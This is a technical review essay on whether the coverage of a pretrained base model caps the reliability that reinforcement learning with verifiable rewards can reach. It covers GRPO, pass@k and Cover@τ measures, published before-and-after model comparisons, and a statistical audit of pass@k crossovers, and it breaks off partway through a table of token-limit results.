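# Pretraining coverage as a limit on the reliability that post-training can reach

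## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers train large language models in stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. Many developers then continue next-token training on a smaller, selected set of data, a stage called mid-training. Any later training is post-training. Today, post-training consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to produce more attempts like the ones that scored well.

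For tasks with checkable answers, the usual form of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. In mathematics the check compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied RLVR directly to a base model, without human-written solutions to imitate. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

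So roughly one attempt in six already succeeded before any of this training. RLVR reinforces successes that the model happens to produce. If all it does is make those successes more frequent, a trained model can become reliable only at tasks its base model already solves occasionally, and any further gain in reliability requires better pretraining.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described the extreme case in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An OpenAI project tried to teach an agent to operate web pages with mouse and keyboard, years before there was a language model to build on. Random clicking almost never earned a reward. "Your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn," he said. Developers now train such agents on top of pretrained language models, which succeed often enough for training to reinforce the successful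 attempts.

### One update of GRPO

Most RLVR methods build on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One update begins with a question and a group of complete attempts at it, called rollouts, which the algorithm samples from the current model. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question and DeepSeek-R1 used 16, while smaller experiments often use 8. The check scores each rollout. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each rollout i from its reward r_i:

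A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally it changes the network's weights to make every token more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a separate penalty (the KL term) keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. With only one correct rollout, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. But as Karpathy, who called this "sucking supervision through a straw", pointed out to Patel, the reinforcement applies to every token of the successful attempt, including any wrong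 turns the model took before it recovered.

If none of a group's eight rollouts is correct, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and subtracting the mean leaves every advantage at 0. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that whenever all rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the group carries no learning signal. Only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the model toward its reference copy regardless of which answer is right. A group of eight successes also carries no signal, but the model has little left to learn from that question. In a worked illustration in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), two questions get eight rollouts each. The harder one yields no success and contributes nothing, while the easier one gets more rollouts than it needs.

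One crude remedy is to keep sampling. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards every question whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and draws more questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the expected number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure on one particular question. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, that number is 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5, 100 at p = 0.01 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001.

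### Pass@k, coverage and the reliability frontier

The success probability p is the chance that a given model solves a given task in one attempt. Averaging p over a set of tasks gives pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging this over the tasks gives pass@k. At large k, pass@k is the practical measure of coverage, meaning the probability a model places on correct responses at all. A task with p = 0.01 counts as only 0.01 of a solved task in pass@1 but as 0.92 in pass@256.

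When k is large, lucky guesses can count as successes. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model got every one right at least once, as would almost any process that kept guessing plausible numbers. They proposed a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks on which p is at least τ. For example, Cover@0.99 is the share of tasks the model gets right at least 99 times in 100. A model's reliability frontier is the plot of Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1.

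Pass@k can be computed from the frontier. Dragoi and colleagues proved that it is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each threshold. For k = 1 the weight is uniform, so the area under the curve equals pass@1. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero, and at k = 256 about 92% of it lies on thresholds below 0.01. Pass@256 is therefore nearly the same whether a model solves a task one time in twenty or every time.

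Their measurements show that the two ends of the frontier can move by different amounts. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, and tested it on harder variants of five kinds of mathematics problem. Cover@0.2 rose from 14.9% to 22.7%, and Cover@0.8 rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. Most of the problems that the trained model solved reliably could have been ones that the starting model already solved at least a fifth of the time.

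### Nines, and two things "reliable" can mean

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy applied the idea to AI in the same interview with Patel, drawing on his years in self-driving. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He roughly estimated that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

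That is an engineer's rule of thumb about one product. He offered no measurement for it and made no claim about pretraining. He was describing the work of patching "pockets of behavior" that turn up when a product is used in the real world. The argument takes little from the rule besides its unit of progress.

"Works 90% of the time" is also ambiguous. Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A solves each task with probability 0.5, while Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but A is inconsistent and cannot reliably repeat its successes, whereas B is perfectly consistent and fails only on tasks it can never solve.

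Evaluators separate the two by measuring pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) presents it alongside pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With four attempts per task, A's pass^4 is 6% and its pass@4 is 94%, while B scores 50% on both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none. With an automatic checker and the chance to retry, A will look excellent, while B will do no better than before.

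Arguments for a pretraining limit often conflate these two meanings. Reinforcement learning can clearly make an inconsistent model consistent, but whether it can fill gaps in coverage is disputed, and those gaps matter when a customer asks for 99.9% reliability across everything users might request. A claim about high reliability therefore needs both a threshold for repeated success on a single task and the share of tasks that meet it. Even these two numbers don't cover all of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency across identical runs as only one of four dimensions, alongside robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

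### The argument, step by step

1. Reinforcement learning learns only from successes that the model samples.
2. It makes those successes frequent.
3. Tasks on which the model never samples a success therefore stay unsolved.
4. The reliability frontier after training therefore follows the coverage of the base model.
5. Pretraining therefore sets the pace at which nines arrive.

Step 1 is close to a description of GRPO, and experimental evidence supports it. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the missing physical setup in five ways. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

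Step 1 is too strong, though, as a claim about every possible algorithm. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the model was more uncertain early in failed rollouts on problems it was about to solve than in failed rollouts on problems that stayed unsolved. They changed GRPO so that groups in which every rollout fails also produce an update. The update penalises the failures with high early uncertainty most, on the theory that the model is easiest to redirect where it is still undecided. Pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 6.6 on AIME 2025. Penalising a wrong attempt doesn't identify the right one, but it frees up probability for alternatives, and sometimes one of those is correct.

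There is plenty of evidence for step 2. Yang also compared 20 released models with the models they started from. The starting models had all learned long-form reasoning before the reinforcement learning began, and 16 of them nearly always finished their answers within the token limit used in training. In all 16 of these cases, the trained model's finished answers to physics problems were right more often, and the token limit could not explain much of the gain. Step 2 has exceptions, because a model can also lose successes during training if they aren't sampled in time.

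Step 3 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. "Never samples a success" describes a finite number of attempts, and p = 0 is a much stronger condition. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all eight of its initial attempts. The model produced a correct attempt on about 65% of them during later training. This is weaker evidence against step 3 than it appears, because chance could explain a good part of it. If p = 0.05 for a problem, the model will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. It then has a 99% chance of at least one success in another hundred attempts, even if it learns nothing in between.

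The same caution applies to sudden breakthroughs. Zhu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and gave each one 64 rollouts per test. In one continuation of the run, an average of 120 problems went from no success to at least one, and 116 went the other way. Rarely solved problems would produce this pattern, because 64 rollouts would sometimes include a success and sometimes not. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved when each model had eight attempts. Only 3.5% of them held up on resampling or reading, so most of the apparent new abilities were not new.

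Besides chance, transfer between tasks may offer a way around step 3. All tasks share one set of weights, so what a model learns on problems it can solve may raise p on problems it has never solved. The GRPO formula doesn't rule this out, because it implies only that a model learns nothing from a group of failures by itself, and step 3 depends on a stronger claim. If transfer is weak, training amounts to sharpening, which moves probability onto correct responses the base model already produces. Strong transfer leads to boundary expansion, where the trained model solves tasks that the base model did not solve in any attempt at the budget tested. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known evidence for sharpening, and much of the later work responds to it.

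### A population of 1,000 tasks

This invented example illustrates step 4. Suppose users bring a model 1,000 equally common tasks. The base model solves 900 of them with p = 0.3, another 90 with p = 0.01, and 9 with p = 0.0001. It never solves the last one, and its pass@1 is 27%. Suppose also that reinforcement learning makes the model perfectly reliable on any task it solves at least once during that training, and that success on one task does not affect any other.

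| Tasks | p in the base model | Overall success once these and all easier tasks are perfect | Rollouts per task for a 95% chance of one success | Chance that a group of 8 contains a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.3 | 90% (one nine) | 9 | 94% |
| 90 | 0.01 | 99% (two nines) | 299 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 99.9% (three nines) | about 30,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0 | never reached | no number is enough | 0 |

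Each rollout count is the number of rollouts, n, needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. It comes from solving 1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95, where p is the probability that a single rollout succeeds. For small p, n is close to 3/p. Making the model reliable at the task takes more rollouts, since one update changes the probabilities only a little.

In this population, the trained model reliably solves the tasks that the base model solves with a probability above some threshold, and that threshold falls as training uses more rollouts per task. The base model solves 99% of the tasks with p of at least 0.01, and a training run with 300 rollouts per task makes the model reliable on roughly that 99%. A run with 30,000 gets close to 99.9%. The base model's coverage therefore depends on how many times each task is sampled. A tester who measured pass@256 would report 98.3% and might conclude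 that training could not reach 99%, although it could reach 99.9% with enough rollouts.

Ordinary training does not draw that many samples per task. With groups of eight, the 90 tasks at p = 0.01 produce an empty group, one with no correct answers, 92 times out of 100. For the 9 hardest solvable tasks, almost every group is empty. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct answers may vanish before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough, because updates from other tasks keep changing the model. In the invented population, a task's p could fall from 0.0001 to zero while the 900 easy tasks improve.

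Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work doesn't hold here. Finding the successes takes about 8,100 rollouts for the 900 easy tasks, 27,000 for the next 90 and 270,000 for the next 9, so each nine takes more rollouts than the last. The rule would hold if p fell only tenfold from one group to the next, because each group would then have a tenth as many tasks and need ten times as many rollouts per task. Whether later nines take more rollouts in practice depends on how quickly p falls across the tail of hard tasks, which we can't learn from an invented population.

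The example also assumes that nothing transfers between tasks, which favors the argument because a hard limit requires that assumption. But it favors the developer by letting them train on the exact tasks users will bring, whereas a real developer has to guess those tasks and hope that reliability carries over.

### Why the last step needs its own evidence

In the invented population, post-training reaches all three nines from one base model without further pretraining, and the number of rollouts determines how quickly it does so. Only the one task at p = 0 requires a better base model. A person can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5.

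Pretraining still affects how much sampling is needed. If a larger base model raised p on the 9 hardest solvable tasks from 0.0001 to 0.01, the search for a first success would shrink from 30,000 rollouts per task to 299. Better pretraining and more sampling are partial substitutes, and which one limits progress depends on which takes fewer resources to increase at the time. Step 5 also assumes that nothing else adds coverage, though mid-training or worked solutions from a stronger model could. It further assumes that coverage of hard tasks grows with pretraining at some steady rate, which is an empirical question that analyzing GRPO cannot settle.

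*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that if RLVR mostly elicits what is already in the pretrained model, then the pretrained model limits what RLVR can achieve. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and that growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year once spending stopped rising, possibly around 2028. At the slower rate, the roughly 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. If pretraining determines how fast models gain nines of reliability, those gains would slow too. Nesov did not treat the condition as established. He thought it clearly possible that RLVR with much more computing power would start to create abilities, as reinforcement learning had done for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and he expected the question to be mostly settled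 by 2028.

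## The 2025 Tsinghua study and the ceiling read from it

Nesov's forecast depends on whether reinforcement learning mostly elicits what a pretrained model already contains. Yue and colleagues, most at Tsinghua University, published a test of this in April 2025. They compared models before and after RLVR, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at every problem. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails on every attempt. They found almost no such problems, and a fair number that only the base model solved.

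DeepSeek's researchers had already published similar curves in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers that were already among its likely candidates, but had not improved its underlying ability. The Tsinghua group asked whether this held more widely.

### What the study measured

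For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly compared trained models released by other groups with their base models. The bases were Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ran from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small, hard ones. For programming and for geometry problems with images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because RLVR on a raw base model tends to be unstable on those tasks.

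The trained models scored higher at k = 1 in every comparison. In mathematics, the base models caught up at some k in the tens or hundreds and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems with free-form answers, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two of the strongest trained models of the time led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at larger k.

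On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version both solved 19 of the 30 problems. The base model alone solved another 4, the trained model alone solved none, and neither solved the remaining 7. With 128 attempts per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model alone solved 18 and the trained model alone solved 5. The base model solved those 5 too when it got 1,024 attempts. A fair comparison would also give the trained model 1,024 attempts at the 18 it missed.

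The group also ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, once with each of six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. Pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six trained models still scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at k = 256.

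The group's own data therefore don't support the summary that base models always score higher at large k, at least up to 256 attempts. These numbers do show that pass@1 can rise by 14 to 18 points while coverage hardly changes, as we would expect from sharpening.

Trained models produce less varied text, which explains part of this. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes output more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved a little at large k but stayed below the base model's.

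Most of the models were small, and critics objected that RLVR might behave differently in frontier models. The latest version of the paper adds a test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from Mistral. According to *Magistral* (2025), the company trained it from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone and raised AIME 2024 pass@1 by nearly 50%. Yue and colleagues found that at k = 1 it solved about 7 more problems than its starting model on AIME 2024 and 8 more on AIME 2025, out of 30 each, and that the gap shrank steadily as k grew. They reported little or no gain at high k, a weaker result than a base model overtaking its trained version. They also wanted to test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but their copy ran at about 50 tokens per second, too slow for thousands of long attempts. Yue and colleagues told the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 that the conclusion "currently holds" for near-frontier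 models, but one model tested on 60 problems is weak evidence for that claim.

Yue and colleagues have been more careful about what reinforcement learning could do in future. On their project page, they deny claiming that it can't take a model beyond what its base model can do, and acknowledge that larger models and more training data might change the outcome.

### Could the base model have written the trained model's solutions?

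Pass@k shows whether a model reaches the right answer, and says nothing about how. To find out whether training had produced new reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the base model found the trained model's solutions. The standard measure is perplexity. For a response of T tokens y_1 … y_T to a problem x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it was on average as unsure as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. The group took two AIME 2024 problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both the base model and the trained model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own, so the trained model was writing the kind of text that the base model was already most likely to produce. The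 base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell further during the training run.

Two problems are a very small sample, and a deeper weakness is that perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual token, to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%, yet the base model would produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model writes much as the base model does, but not that the base model would have found the decisive idea in any practical number of attempts.

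### The height of the crossover

Nesov inferred from these curves that a trained model's pass@1 has a ceiling, however long training continues. In his view, the ceiling is the share of tasks solved at the crossover, the value of k at which the base model's curve overtakes the trained model's. If so, a model could reach 99.8% in a single attempt only if its base model already exceeded 99.8% at the crossover.

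For any single checkpoint, the ceiling follows from the definition of pass@k. Pass@k can't fall as k grows, so a model's pass@1 is never above its own pass@k, which equals the base model's at the crossover. If the curves meet at 80%, that checkpoint has a pass@1 of at most 80%. But further training produces a new checkpoint, whose curve may meet the base model's at a higher point. Treating the crossover as a limit on further training therefore assumes that more training does not raise it. Nesov thought the crossover's height looked stable across algorithms and amounts of training, but that it probably depended on things developers can change, such as the strength of the pretrained model, the training tasks and the length of reasoning allowed.

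Yue and colleagues published figures that allow a partial test. They saved their GRPO run at three points:

| Model | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.5 / 96.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 9.9 / 67.2 |
| After 150 steps | 74.4 / 97.2 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 26.1 / 66.3 |
| After 300 steps | 75.4 / 96.0 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 33.6 / 65.3 |
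| After 450 steps | 76.3 / 95.4 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 42.5 / 64.3 |

If the curves cross only once, two points on each are enough to bound the pass rate at which they cross. If the trained model is still ahead at k = 256, the curves cross at a larger k, where the pass rate is at least the trained model's pass@256. If it is behind, they have already crossed, at a pass rate no higher than that figure. On MATH500, the pass rate at the crossover was therefore at least 97.2% after 150 steps and at most 95.4% after 450, so more training lowered it. On the held-out problems, the upper bound fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, which suggests that the crossover fell there too but doesn't prove it.

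Changing the RL algorithm changed the ceiling slightly. On the held-out problems, it was at least 69.7% with Reinforce++ and at most 67.0% with DAPO. Drawing 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 also raised pass@128, even though the group could run only 220 steps at that setting and pass@1 had not caught up with the 8-rollout run. The base model still overtook the trained model as more samples were drawn. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and cut pass@128 sharply. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the training method, but nothing the group tried raised it by much.

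This supports Nesov's premise for one 7-billion-parameter model over 450 steps. It doesn't test the ceiling, because no trained model came near it. Held-out pass@1 stopped at 28.3%, more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. On the training problems, pass@1 was still rising when the run ended. Demonstrating a ceiling would require a model whose pass@1 had risen to the crossover and stayed there.

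### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, allowed many more attempts. They compared released models with the models they were trained from on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 on most of the others. They sorted every task by which of the two models had solved it at least once. The starting models had all learned long-form reasoning from earlier fine-tuning, so none was a base model in the strict sense.

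| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost in training | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, even for ProRL, a family of unusually long training runs meant to expand what the model could solve. Some of this movement must be noise, since a task that a model solves once in 8,000 attempts may be counted as solved or unsolved by chance. But noise alone would produce roughly equal gains and losses. The difference between 16 gains and 23 losses for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is small enough to be chance, but the difference between 48 gains and 175 losses for ProRL is too large.

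The losses are small compared with the thousands of tasks that both models solve, but they are large when reliability is measured in nines. AceReason-Nemotron-14B lost 23 of the 2,441 tasks its starting model could solve, or 0.94%. Even if it solved all the rest every time, its success rate over those 2,441 tasks would be about 99.1%, which is two nines and short of the 99.9% needed for three.

On MATH500, though, something other than missing coverage kept AceReason-Nemotron-7B from its second nine, or 99% reliability. Its 7-billion-parameter starting model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, solved 499 of the 500 problems within 8,192 attempts, and AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved the same 499. The curves therefore meet at 99.8%, the figure in Nesov's example. Yet Wu and colleagues measured the trained model's average single-attempt accuracy at 95.8%, up from 94.0%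 before training. The failure rate fell by less than a third, whereas adding a nine requires a tenfold cut.

Whether a problem counts as "gained" also depends on the number of attempts. AceReason's developers had reported four AIME 2024 problems that their 7-billion-parameter model solved within 64 attempts and its starting model did not. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. This is evidence of the starting model's untapped potential, as they argued, but a success that takes thousands of attempts would hardly ever appear in a training group of 8 or 16 rollouts. If the developers kept AIME 2024 out of the training data, the model improved on these problems through transfer from others. The limit argument depends on transfer being weak, and here it was strong enough to turn a very rare success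 into one that showed up within 64 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random on each attempt would solve about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts, since 1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77% in the same number of attempts. A high pass@1024 on this contest is therefore weak evidence of ability, and the base model could have solved many of its extra problems by guessing.

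Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read solutions by hand. They first asked the base model for AIME 2024 answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. For the hardest of these, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they read every solution that ended in the correct answer. The base model had solved 7 such problems. One case was ambiguous, and 5 of the other 6 had at least one valid solution. The trained model had solved 6, of which 4 had a valid solution. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. So the base model does sometimes reason its way to rare successes, though six AIME problems are too few to estimate how often.

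In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the check and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model that the DAPO recipe produces from it.

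Ordinary pass@k gave the same result as in the Tsinghua study, with the base model catching up with the trained one and then passing it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized its solutions. In one problem, about a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

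If the judge is right, this is boundary expansion at a budget of 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues list their use of a language model as judge among their limitations. They checked by hand cases where the judge had rejected all of a model's correct answers, and agreed that the errors were real. The judge could still be biased against the base model, which writes much less, because the judge's instructions treat missing steps as a fault and a terse but sound solution might fail. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 1,247 tokens per AIME 2024 response for Qwen2.5-32B and 6,908 for DAPO-Qwen-32B.

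The advantage was also confined to a few tests. It was much smaller on MATH500 and the AMC 2023 contest, where the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, and absent on Minerva. When training started from a distilled model, one already fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, Wen and colleagues found no clear gap in mathematics at large K, even on their own measure.

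Their explanation of the AIME result fits sharpening better than they suggest. They proved that GRPO makes correct reasoning more frequent even though it rewards only answers, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. In their notation, p_c is the chance that the model reasons correctly, α and β are the chances of a right answer after correct and after flawed reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For large groups, the average advantage of a correct chain is

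(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

which is positive whenever α exceeds β. But if p_c is 0, the theorem gives training nothing to work with. It accounts for a model that guesses less and reasons soundly more often, and leaves open where sound reasoning on a wholly unfamiliar problem would come from.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly nearly every time. But for the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. A developer who checked only the answers would miss this and count those questions as nearly solved. GRPO can't correct the reasoning in the other 30%, because it gets no training signal once all the answers in a group are correct.

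### Programs, where guessing rarely works

A program has to pass every unit test, so a model is unlikely to solve a coding problem by luck. Yue and colleagues used this to answer the guessing objection. They tested a Qwen model before and after RLVR on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and saw the same pattern as in mathematics. On about fifty consecutive problems with published results, the starting model solved 23, including four the trained model missed, and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

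Wen and colleagues got the opposite result with different models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from up to K = 1,024 on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench they tried. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same distilled model, also stayed ahead on the one version they tested it on. At large K, the whole difference came from medium and hard problems.

Wu and colleagues tested the same two pairs with 2,048 attempts and found no advantage for the trained models. On version 5, the starting model solved 62.8% of the problems, AceReason 62.5% and Skywork 62.2%. On version 6, the figures were 64.1%, 63.4% and 62.6%. Of the version 5 problems, AceReason solved 5 that the starting model missed and failed on 6 that the starting model solved. The curves may meet between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the two groups may have run the models under different settings.

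The guessing objection therefore weakens the Tsinghua result on AIME but doesn't overturn it in general. In the coding experiments, where guessing is nearly impossible, the results range from a modest loss of coverage to a gain that may disappear if the number of attempts is doubled. None of these experiments shows RLVR enabling a model to solve a large class of problems that the starting model couldn't.

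### Distillation widens coverage

Yue and colleagues found that one kind of post-training, distillation, clearly widened coverage. In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. They compared four related models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its instruction-tuned version, a version trained with RLVR, and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's long solutions. The distilled model's pass@k curve lay well above the base model's across the whole range of k.

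The difference arises because distillation raises the probability of every token in the teacher's solution, including steps that the student would almost never have taken on its own. The first step of the limit argument therefore does not apply to distillation, even though it takes place after pretraining.

Perplexity measurements by Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their smallest starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had learned from R1's solutions. On AIME 2024 problems that both this model and its RLVR-trained successor failed, the starting model's perplexity was 1.82 on R1's solutions and 8.76 on solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Reinforcement learning raised these to 2.20 and 14.91, so both sets of solutions became less likely under the model. Wu and colleagues point out that differences in writing style account for some of the gap between R1 and Claude.

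A small model's own pretraining does not by itself determine what post-training can reach. A developer with access to a better model can extend the small model's coverage by fine-tuning it on the better model's solutions. The developer of the best model has no better model to use this way. DeepSeek produced R1 by reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. The Tsinghua group hoped to learn how much of R1's ability came from the base model and how much from reinforcement learning by testing R1-Zero, but it could not afford to run the test.

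## A 2026 audit of the crossover, and the tasks that training breaks

The case for a ceiling rests largely on plots in which a base model's pass@k curve overtakes the trained model's. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), Chen Yang, a statistician at Texas A&M University, checked whether these crossovers are real and what causes them. Few of the crossovers in public models pass a proper statistical test, and those that pass come from a small group of problems that training breaks.

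### Testing a whole curve

Researchers usually judge a crossover by eye, sometimes with an error bar at each value of k. A crossover means that the trained model is ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one, so it involves at least two values of k, while each error bar covers only one. Searching 256 values of k for a point where the curves cross also creates many opportunities for a false positive. Correcting for 256 separate tests would be too strict, because results at neighboring values, such as pass@100 and pass@101, come from the same rollouts and are almost perfectly correlated.

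Yang's test compares the two models problem by problem. If a model solves a problem in c of n attempts, the standard estimate of its pass@k on that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Subtracting the base model's estimate from the trained model's, and averaging over problems, gives a difference curve. To find out how far luck could move this curve, the test gives each problem a random weight, keeps that weight the same at every k, and recomputes the curve's deviations 4,000 times. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. The test certifies a crossover only if the band lies wholly above zero at one k and wholly below zero at a larger one.

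Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one model passed, a 7-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo family. It passed narrowly, with its band dropping below zero at k = 114 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After a correction for the number of models tested, none passed. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence for sharpening, and all four show a visible crossover between k = 25 and k = 74.

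A crossover may be real even if it fails the test. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts each would detect a real loss of the observed size only 21% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts. For another model, DeepScaleR, a total of about a million attempts gives a 97% chance of detection when spread over 4,000 problems, but 75% when spread over 1,000. The 30 AIME problems from a single year therefore provide very little evidence either way.

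### What the token limit does to the curves

An attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as a failure. Models tend to write at different lengths before and after RLVR, so the same limit can penalize one much more than the other. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR from one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Yang tested the pair on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

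| Token limit | Starting model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
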